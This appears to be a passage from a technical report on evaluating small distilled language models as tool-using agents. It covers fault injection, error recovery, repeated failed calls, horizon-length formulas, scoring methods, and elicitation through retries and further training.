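If evaluators wait for errors to happen, each model faces a different set. Fault injection avoids this by making the harness return a false error or a wrong result at a chosen point. Kraishan did this on 24 BFCL tasks with six models, for a total of 1,920 trials. Some trials had no fault, and each of the others had one of four:

- The tool reports a timeout.
- The tool disappears from the list of available tools.
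- The tool rejects a parameter, as if someone had renamed it.
- The tool works but returns a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

The first three faults come with an explicit error message, but the last does not. Each fault occurs once. A language model was given the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told which trials contained faults. It agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

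The agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. If $h$ is the share of faults that the agents flagged and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, a simple correction gives the share they really noticed:

$$d=\frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

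After correction for false alarms, the detection rates are 88% for explicit errors and 44% for silent ones, a wider gap than in the uncorrected figures. The correction assumes that agents raise false alarms as often when they have missed a fault as when there is none. Agents detected all three kinds of explicit error at nearly the same rate, although the three require different responses. The agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result.

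The six models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, and the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. Most of these are not small distilled models. A 7B distilled model might well miss more wrong values, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

The recovery results also need a baseline, or an evaluator would blame faults for failures that happen without them. Kraishan counted a recovery when the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a run by the same model without a fault. Two runs without faults matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models vary from run to run. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, about 60% of runs matched, which is within that variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%.

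The result for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks. The fault changed what the agent read but not the environment, so an agent could give the user a false number and still count as having recovered.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop in success on tasks where later steps depend on earlier results. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and includes both permanent faults and ones that go away after one call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 77% of tasks without faults, 49% with a temporary explicit error, 27% with a permanent one and about 6% with silent faults. Qwen3.6-27B fell from 42% without faults to 5% with silent ones.

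A prompt that warned of possible failures helped some models far more than others, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on temporary silent faults from 7% to 43% but Qwen3.6-27B's only from 5% to 11%. Kraishan tried a single sentence asking the model to check each result and found no improvement, so the wording or the task may matter. Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance does. A larger student might therefore remain bad at recovery even as it gets better at undisturbed tasks. But their smallest models have 27 and 35 billion parameters, so this trend may not hold for students with 7 billion.

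### What reasoning changes after a fault

Kraishan's six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family. On the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within the margin of error.

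It is surprising that a model could change its plan more often while noticing fewer faults. This may be partly because Kraishan counted an agent as having missed a problem if it recognised the problem but didn't mention it. That could disadvantage reasoning models if they work out the problem in a trace the judge doesn't see. The result also depends heavily on the Qwen pair, where the reasoning model's rate of noticing faults was 16.6 points lower. The difference for the DeepSeek pair was 4.0 points and could easily be due to chance.

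Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee recovery either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of trials where they didn't. These figures combine different kinds of fault, and wrong values were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Within each kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but this association weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. Evaluators therefore can't use a score for noticing faults in place of a score for recovery, or the reverse.

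### Repeating a failed call

After a fault, the agents in Kraishan's trials called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of cases, usually with changed arguments. They made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2% of trials, so an evaluator who counts every return to the same tool as a loop will greatly overstate how often agents loop.

Much smaller models are more prone to exact repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It compared how likely each model was to write a tool call before the call was attempted and after the failed call and its error message were added to the record. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. With greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases,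 compared with 0% before the failure.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. This splits the increase into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{call}\mid\text{failure in record})}{P(\text{call}\mid\text{before attempt})}=\Delta_{\text{copy}}+\Delta_{\text{meaning}}$$

The copying term is the change when the record contains the call and a neutral reply. The meaning term is the further change when an error message replaces that reply. In another case of self-conditioning, 83% of the effect came from copying, and the meaning term was small. If the models understood errors perfectly, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying.

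Telling the model not to repeat the failed call made no real difference, and the instruction put the call's text in the context again. Deleting the failed call made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because a model with greedy decoding produces the same output when given the same context. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones and didn't test models trained on long traces, so the size of the effect in DeepSeek's distilled models is unknown.

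Repeating a failed call makes sense after a timeout, because the second attempt may well succeed, but it won't work if the call still lacks a required password. The evaluator should therefore count repeated calls separately for each kind of error.

### How the harness delivers the error

Woo and colleagues made this distinction and found that the right response can depend on where the error appears in the conversation. They wrote 60 scenarios with three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, change the argument named in the error message after a correctable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

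Harnesses normally put the error in a tool message. The researchers tried removing the failed call and restating it, with its error, in the user's message. They also tried adding a sentence of guidance, such as that a retry should succeed. The percentages show how often two of the models took the correct next action:

| Model and error | Tool message | Tool message with guidance | Restated | Restated with guidance |
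|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, correctable | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correctable | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

When the usual tool message reported an error, Qwen3-8B almost always gave up, even when a retry would have worked. Restating the error without guidance made it retry, including in many cases where it should have stopped. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool whatever the error was, but it stopped in 59 of 60 cases with a permanent error once the researchers kept the failed call in the record and put a note in a new user message. Both models have about eight billion parameters, but they fail in nearly opposite ways, and the layout of the conversation affects both.

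The researchers then built this last version into their engine, which had to recognise and classify errors by itself. With the same weights and tools, the engine raised the success rate on explicit errors in ToolMaze by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly all of the gain came from temporary errors, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. Permanent errors kept the model from finishing the task, so success meant only that it stopped calling tools, and that rate rose from 48.3% to 51.0%.

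The 14.2 points can't be attributed only to where the message appears, because the engine also supplied advice on what to do next. An evaluator should leave that advice out when testing whether a student can diagnose an error by itself, but include it when testing what a user could achieve with the student, because anyone who can write a harness can add it. The engine's advice probably wasn't the best possible, since it was right for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and a harness given the exact type of each error scored another 16.8 points higher.

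The change that helped elsewhere made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because correcting one step seldom changes how a long task ends. All the runs used greedy decoding, so the effect could differ at the settings that developers recommend.

A test can also vary the wording of the error message. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares six versions of each message, including one that says only that the operation failed, one that explains the cause, and ones that add either the right or the wrong next step to the explanation. (MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) Running a student on such versions of the same failure shows how much of its weakness comes from the message. If a clearer message raises its recovery rate from 20% to 45%, the harness's original message caused 25 points of its 80% failure rate,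 and only the remaining 55 points might reflect a real limit on the student's ability.

The harness can also affect whether the user sees a failure. Woo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B six tasks each that required fetching data from a service that refused access. With ordinary error messages, the models wrote a results file in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, and must have invented the contents. With the new delivery, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Better delivery can't help when a fault produces no error message, so the harness or the user would have to check the results independently.

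## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

A small error rate per step can ruin a long task. A model that gets 97% of its steps right has a 74% chance of finishing 10 steps without an error, but only a 22% chance of finishing 50. Researchers usually summarize this decline with the horizon length, the number of steps at which a model's chance of an error-free run falls below a set level, normally 50%. A student that fails to notice wrong results and repeats failed calls will presumably have a short horizon. But the measured length also depends on what the evaluator counts as a step and as a success.

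### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the horizon length from the accuracy of a single step. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $s=50\%$, the horizon is 14 steps for $p=0.95$, 69 for $p=0.99$ and 693 for $p=0.999$, rounding up. When $p$ is close to 1, the horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a short test but makes the horizon ten times as long.

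For the same reason, an evaluator can't work out the horizon from a short test. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 100 single steps right. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% would do this about 90% of the time, but one with 97% accuracy would still do it about 5% of the time. Their horizons are 693 and 23 steps, so the evaluator has to run long tasks to tell them apart.

The formula rests on two assumptions:

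1. The chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before.
2. The model never repairs an error, so a single mistake ruins the run.

Measuring the horizon at two success rates gives a rough check on whether accuracy stays constant during a run. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. A larger share suggests that errors become more frequent as the run goes on, while a smaller share suggests that some tasks in the test are much harder than others.

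### Allowing for repaired errors

Agents do repair some of their errors, as in the calendar example, where the model restored a line it had wrongly deleted. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that the model repairs a share $r$ of its errors at once and without using up any steps. A step then ruins the task with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the horizon becomes

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln\left(1-(1-p)(1-r)\right)}$$

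This extension is a simplification for illustration, not a published result, and the values of $r$ below are assumed.

| Share of errors repaired | Horizon at $p=0.97$ | Horizon at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 steps | 69 steps |
| 20% | 29 steps | 87 steps |
| 50% | 46 steps | 139 steps |
| 80% | 116 steps | 347 steps |

Repairing half of all errors helps about as much as making half as many errors. Two models with the same step accuracy can therefore have very different horizons, and poor recovery hurts a student most on long tasks. The table probably overstates the benefit of repair, because real repairs take extra turns and some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

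Using a benchmark's error recovery rate as $r$ would be a mistake, because that rate counts finished tasks, not repaired errors, and a long task can contain several errors that all need repair. With $p=0.97$ and $r=0.5$, the benchmark's recovery rate would be 47% on 10-step tasks and 32% on 50-step tasks. The model would seem to get worse at recovering, although it repairs half of its errors in both cases.

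### The running-sum task

To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. They tested each model on 100 random versions of the task. The models were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and they had to answer directly, without any reasoning.

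All the models except the two smallest, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Within each family, the larger models stayed above 50% for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on the first turn.

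The models were almost perfectly accurate over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else. Qwen3-8B had a similar problem in the log-file task, where it lost track of which of its commands had worked.

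Some of the errors were in answer format, especially for Qwen3-8B. It often wrote out the whole addition between the answer tags, where the rules allowed only the result, and this counted as a failure. In most settings only about a tenth of answers had format errors, so they don't explain the overall decline. But Qwen3-8B's horizon is short partly because the rules banned written working, which a real user would have no reason to do.

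### How earlier errors lead to later ones

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the run went on, so the models weren't just carrying old errors forward. The growing context could explain the decline, and so could self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make it more likely to err again.

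To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which shows an effect of length. It fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. The record was equally long in each case, so the errors must have caused the additional drop.

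Larger models handled length better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. A larger student might therefore handle long contexts better but still become more error-prone after its first mistake.

A user can reduce the effect by changing the harness. Gemma3-12B made fewer errors when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and keeping fewer turns worked better. This suits the running sum because the model needs only the last total, but in the calendar example it could remove the record of the deleted line, which the model still needs. Gumaan's remedy of replacing a failed call with a short description of the error keeps more of the useful information.

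Asking the models to check their previous total worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models early on, when they could write out their reasoning, but the checks soon filled the context. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on hardly improved. They often overthought the check and made new arithmetic errors.

Self-conditioning probably also affects real agents, though the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched expert notes on failed runs for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld's household tasks, 33% on the shopping site WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it never learned the correct step, as Pipis and colleagues showed for loops. Nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes corrected in the record,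 so it's unclear which cause was responsible.

### Thinking models and what they mean for students

With thinking switched on, planted errors no longer lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Alternatively, the models may work on each turn more independently because the software removes the reasoning traces of earlier turns. The traces the researchers read didn't refer back to earlier answers.

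Sinha and colleagues describe the models in this test only as Qwen3 thinking models, but their other tests of the family include the 4B, 8B and 14B versions. Qwen3-8B is a distilled model. If it was among the models tested here, then a small distilled model was unaffected by a record full of errors, which would be evidence against the view that distilled models are brittle by nature. In that case, reinforcement learning on the model itself would also be a less likely explanation for the result than Sinha and colleagues suggest.

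DeepSeek's distilled models might behave differently because, unlike Qwen3-8B, they were never trained to continue from their own text. Sinha and colleagues didn't test them, but did test their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on a version of the task that gives the model all the words at once. R1 could add more than 100 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than about six when it had to answer directly. Long reasoning traces therefore gave R1 a large advantage on this kind of task, but the distilled models may or may not share it.

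An evaluator could easily test whether errors in earlier turns lower the student's later accuracy, since a short program can generate any number of new running-sum tasks. The evaluator would run the student with thinking on, at its recommended settings, once with a correct record of earlier turns and once with errors planted in that record. If accuracy at turn 100 is the same in both cases, earlier errors are unlikely to explain the student's failures on agentic tasks.

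That result would not rule out self-conditioning within a single trace. Removing old traces protects a model only from text it wrote in earlier turns, and the loops Pipis and colleagues studied arose while the model was still writing its first answer. Size also still mattered among thinking models. When each turn contained ten words, the thinking models made more errors, and the smaller ones had shorter horizons.

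### How breakdown differs between domains

The running-sum task gives the model its plan one word at a time, but most agentic tasks don't provide a plan. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of longer tasks: using websites, operating a computer through commands, querying databases and moving objects with a simulated robot. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks, and they collected over 3,100 runs on it, mainly by GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet.

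Wang and colleagues define a task's length as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, for example. A simple task therefore doesn't count as long even if an agent makes 50 attempts at it. They lengthened the computer and database tasks by inserting extra steps, and the website and robot tasks by joining separate tasks together.

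In all four domains, success fell gradually at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came early on website tasks and later on computer and database tasks. Robot tasks became much harder when extended even slightly. Past the drop, the two models had similarly low scores on everything except the robot tasks, so a test that is too long can hide a difference between models. An evaluator who tests a 7B student only on long tasks may conclude that it is no better than a 1.5B one, when the tasks are too long for both.

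The sharp drop doesn't match the formula, in which each extra step removes the same proportion of the remaining chance of success. Self-conditioning is one possible reason. Another is that Wang and colleagues plot success against the number of subtasks, not steps. If each added subtask requires more steps than the last, a constant error rate per step can produce a gentle decline followed by a steep one. The early drop on websites also doesn't show that models make more errors per click, because one subtask there can involve many pages and forms.

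A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. Poor planning, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and accumulated errors made up about 72% of them, and the rest involved limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. In one case of a forgotten constraint, a shopping agent filtered for new products, browsed for a long time and then put a refurbished one in the cart. On 40 failed runs, the language model agreed with one human annotator more closely than two human annotators agreed with each other (0.84 against 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model may have reproduced that annotator's interpretation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

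The running sum has no constraints to forget, so a student model could do well on it and still fail a shopping task. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling success on their task necessary but not sufficient. The same shopping task can also become harder when more text comes before it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks placed in a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, although the information they needed was still in the context.

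HORIZON includes no small open models, so it can't show where a distilled model would start to fail. It does show that an evaluator shouldn't use a horizon measured in one domain to predict failure in another.

### Strict and partial scores

Models that differ greatly can all score zero on a benchmark. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) scores conversations in two ways. Under strict precision, a conversation counts only if the model makes the right number of calls and chooses the right tool in every one. Flexible precision gives credit for the share of calls with the right tool. Neither score depends on whether the arguments are correct.

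| Model | Strict, multi-turn | Flexible, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on tool use | 0.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 16.1% |

The strict scores alone don't distinguish Qwen3-8B from Claude 4.6 Sonnet, or show any benefit from training Qwen3-8B on about 390,000 examples of tool use. The horizon formula explains why so many scores are zero. If a model chooses the right tool 60% of the time and a conversation needs eight calls, its chance of a perfect conversation is $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 36 conversations. On a set that small, such a model would more likely than not score zero, and the 8.3% for Qwen3-32B would mean three perfect conversations.

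Liang and colleagues examined 30 multi-turn conversations to find when the first error occurred. The original Qwen3-8B completed two turns without an error in only one conversation (3.3%), compared with 50% for the trained model. The original model's first error was an unreadable call in 30% of conversations. The trained model never began with that error, and its first errors were about evenly divided between wrong tools and wrong arguments. Evaluators can use existing logs to plot the same survival curve for any student model, showing the share of conversations still free of errors after each turn. This is much more informative than a final score of zero.

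These results probably understate what the models can do in practice. Liang and colleagues compared the calls with a fixed reference instead of running them, so no model could see an error message and correct itself. This amounts to setting $r$ to zero in the repair formula. They also counted a conversation as failed if it contained even one harmless extra call. Finally, they switched reasoning off wherever they could, and Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in Qwen3 when its reasoning was off.

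Partial scores, by contrast, can overstate success. Getting 39% of the calls right may be useless if each call depends on the one before, but very useful if a person is there to correct the rest. Reporting both scores, along with the survival curve, avoids having to choose between them. DeepSeek's students had partial scores below 9% in every ACBench environment, so strict scoring isn't the main reason they do badly.

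### Steps and human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures task length by how long the work takes a person, regardless of how long it takes the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes and reanalyses METR's method, which uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. For most tasks, METR timed several engineers and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the other 29%, it used a time given by an expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes.

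Steps don't convert into minutes at a fixed rate. The calendar repair took the model six turns. A programmer who knows the 400-year rule might finish it in two minutes, while one who has to look it up might need fifteen. If the harness ran the tests automatically after each edit, the model would need only four turns, but the human time would stay the same. How steps are grouped into turns can also change a single model's performance. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions constant, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer long ones, while Gemma3-12B did worst with turns of intermediate length.

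METR's original method also assumes a different curve. It models the odds of success as

$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where $t$ is the human working time and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each model. Each doubling of $t$ lowers the log-odds by the same amount, $\beta$. With a constant error rate per step, each doubling of the number of steps squares the probability of success instead, so a model at 50% falls to 25% and then to about 6%. On a set of mathematical programming problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that METR's curve and one based on a constant rate of decay in human time ranked models alike and gave horizons of similar size. A good fit to either curve is therefore weak evidence about why a model fails.

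Tasks don't get steadily harder for models as the time they take humans increases. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Small models' horizons may well fall in this flat range, where a modest gain from better settings or more training could look dramatic when measured in minutes.

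Time horizons also vary with the choice of tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured leading models without written reasoning, found that a model's horizon on a single benchmark was usually within a factor of ten of its overall horizon. Benchmarks with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons. A factor of ten is the difference between a six-minute task and an hour-long one, so an evaluator can't apply a horizon measured on one set of tasks to a student doing different tasks. METR's results for leading models are even less useful for predicting a 7B student's horizon.

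Counting steps in a fixed harness is better for finding out why a student fails, because the evaluator can lengthen the task without changing the individual step. Human working time is better for estimating how much of a person's work the student could take over, provided the tasks resemble that work and enough of them are short. If a student fails every task of an hour or more, the evaluator needs shorter tasks to find how far below an hour its horizon lies.

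## Finding out which failures can be repaired

A student model that fails as released may succeed after an afternoon's work. Anyone who downloads open weights can change the settings, rewrite the harness, run the model many times and train it further. An evaluator has to try these things too, because a failure limits risk only if it persists after them. This effort to get the best performance from a model is called elicitation.

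The evaluator should put as much effort into repairs as the user they have in mind could. Someone with one graphics card can retry a task all night but may not be able to train a model against a larger teacher. It therefore makes sense to try the least demanding repairs first, and to record the work and compute each one took and which failures remained. Changes to the temperature, the parser and how error messages reach the model take almost no work or compute and remove many loops and failed calls. Repeated attempts take more, and further training takes more still. The evaluator should develop the repairs on one set of tasks and run the final test on another, because repairs developed on the test tasks can raise the score without improving the model.

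### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a success. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give 90%. If the chance is 1%, 20 attempts give only 18%. In the calendar example, a user could leave a poor model running overnight and use the twelve automated tests to find the one attempt that worked. The sampling temperature must be above 0, because greedy decoding produces nearly the same run every time.

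Retrying single steps is far more efficient than retrying whole tasks. If a model completes a ten-step task 5% of the time and the steps are equally hard, it succeeds at each step about 74% of the time. A user who can check only the final result needs 20 full runs on average, or up to 200 step attempts. If the harness can check every step and undo a bad one, each step takes about 1.35 tries on average, so the whole task takes 13 or 14 attempts.

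These figures are too optimistic when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average score is 5%, but 20 attempts at each task solve only 44% of the tasks, and no number of attempts solves more than half. Another model with the same score might always solve 5% of the tasks and never solve the others, so retrying would gain nothing. An evaluator can't distinguish these models by running each task once, but can by running each task several times and counting the tasks solved at least once. This measure is called pass@k for $k$ attempts.

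In *SteerDistill*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of correlated errors in agents with weights stored at low precision. They took failed runs on the multi-turn part of BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, and located turns where the agent had departed from a successful run. They restored the situation just before each of those turns and let the agent try again four times. The agent got at least one of the four tries right at only 9.6% of the turns.

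This rose to 82.3% when a teacher model compared the failed reply with the successful run and wrote a hint about what the agent had overlooked. The teacher was the same model at full precision, so the improvement probably came mostly from having a successful run to compare with. The agents could take the right action, but retrying rarely led them to notice what they had missed, such as the fact that a file-reading tool worked only in the current directory.

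Retrying also depends on the checker. If it accepts every correct result and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted result is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

When $p$ and $f$ are both 5%, only 51% of the answers that pass the check are correct, even though the user has thrown out most of the failures. Many tasks have no automatic checker, and taking the most common answer instead doesn't help much when the model is right only one time in 20, because the most common answer is then usually wrong.

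Some attempts are also expensive or impossible to undo. A model that edits a copy of the calendar program can discard the copy and start again, but one that has booked a non-refundable ticket can't get the money back. An evaluator should therefore report the pass@k score together with the checker it depends on, the cost of each attempt, and whether the attempt can be undone.

### Training on recorded runs

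Retrying leaves the model's habits unchanged. To change them, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, trained students on complete runs by a larger agent, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The agent could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and run Python code. For a question $x$, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(r_t,a_t\mid x,h_t\right)$$

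where $r_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $h_t$ is the record of all earlier steps, including the tools' results. The results appear in the context but not among the text to be predicted, so the student learns to respond to them and not to invent them. DeepSeek's training set contained almost nothing of this kind.

The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model. It attempted 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems once each, and Kang and colleagues kept only the successful runs. They trained a small set of added weights on four GPUs, which is cheap by the standards of the field. For comparison, they trained other students on the teacher's text-only solutions. The table gives the average scores, in percent, on four factual and four mathematical tests:

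| Model | Text only, untrained | Text only, trained | Agent, untrained | Agent, trained | Agent, trained, with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 20.3 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 29.2 | 27.7 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.2 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| 32B (teacher) | 39.5 | – | 46.0 | – | – |

Before training, the three smallest models did worse with tools than without, often because they wrote code that was wrong or that the harness couldn't read. Training on fewer than 3,000 examples reversed this. The models had evidently failed to use tools because they lacked training, since even a model with half a billion parameters could learn from the examples.

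The study's most striking comparisons need qualification. The 0.5B agent matched the 1.5B student trained on text-only reasoning (21.9 against 21.2), but only with both additions. When Kang and colleagues gave that student retrieved documents as well, it scored 24.6. The 7B agent beat its 32B teacher (42.6 against 39.5) when the teacher worked without tools, but the teacher scored 46.0 with the same tools.

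One of the additions changes how the teacher starts. The teacher tended to begin calculating at once when it worked as an agent, and it solved fewer MATH problems than when it reasoned in text (69.2% against 79.2%). Kang and colleagues therefore made it begin each run with the first step of a text-only solution. This raised the students' average scores by about one to two points, but also led them to search less and state more facts from memory.

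The other addition, a form of retrying, has the student write eight candidate actions at each step. The harness discards those that crash and picks the most common result among the rest. This added only 0.3 to 2.2 points, because an interpreter detects code that crashes but not code that runs and gives a wrong answer.

All eight tests end with a single answer, and Kang and colleagues limited each run to five steps, too few for the six-turn calendar repair. Searching an encyclopedia doesn't alter it, so the students never had to undo their own damage or keep track of what they had changed. The text-only students had learned from fairly short solutions, not from the long traces of a model like DeepSeek-R1. The results therefore show that small models can learn to use tools, but not that they can keep a long task going or that the same training would repair one of DeepSeek's students.

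*Agentic-R1* gives direct evidence by retraining DeepSeek's 7B student on about 2,600 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned in text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote code. One of these teachers attempted each problem, then the other continued from that attempt. If the first attempt was wrong and the second was right, the student trained on both, joined by a sentence about changing approach.

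The retrained student used code on 79% of a set of combinatorics problems with large answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 44.5% to 49.4%. Its average over five mathematics tests hardly changed (63.1% before, 62.8% after). A further round of training on the student's own attempts, with a teacher's check or correction added, raised the average to 67.4%. The researchers warn that the model may repeat itself after this round.

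In the same study, a simpler version of the repair made the student much worse on AMC, another set of competition problems. The student scored 84.8% before retraining, 50.8% after retraining on examples that each came from only one teacher, and 82.2% after retraining on the joined solutions. An evaluator who had tried only the simpler version might have concluded that the model couldn't learn to combine tools and reasoning.

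### Training on the student's own states

Recorded runs of a competent agent mostly show the situations that such an agent gets into. A student that opens the wrong file may end up in a situation its training never covered. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over 50 steps, it gets about 11 wrong on average, compared with 0.5 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. This is an extreme case, since real students do recover sometimes, but it shows how a student can fail even if it imitates its teacher almost perfectly.

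On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations it gets itself into. The student carries out the task, and the teacher grades each token by how probable it would have made the alternatives at that point. A common form of the grade is

$$D=\sum_v p_\theta(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where $p_\theta(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $v$. Suppose there are only two options, repeating a failed call or trying something new. If the student repeats with probability 90% and the teacher with 5%, $D$ is about 2.4, and training pushes the student strongly towards the teacher's choice. Unlike reinforcement learning, which may give one reward at the end of a run, this gives the student a correction at every token.

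*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on ALFWorld's household tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Qwen3-0.6B completed 1.4% of the tasks before training, 2.9% after training on the teacher's runs and 55.0% after on-policy distillation. The teacher completed 61.4%. The gap between the two methods is probably exaggerated, because the paper lists the same very low learning rate for all methods, and at that rate the students trained on the teacher's runs may have learned little.

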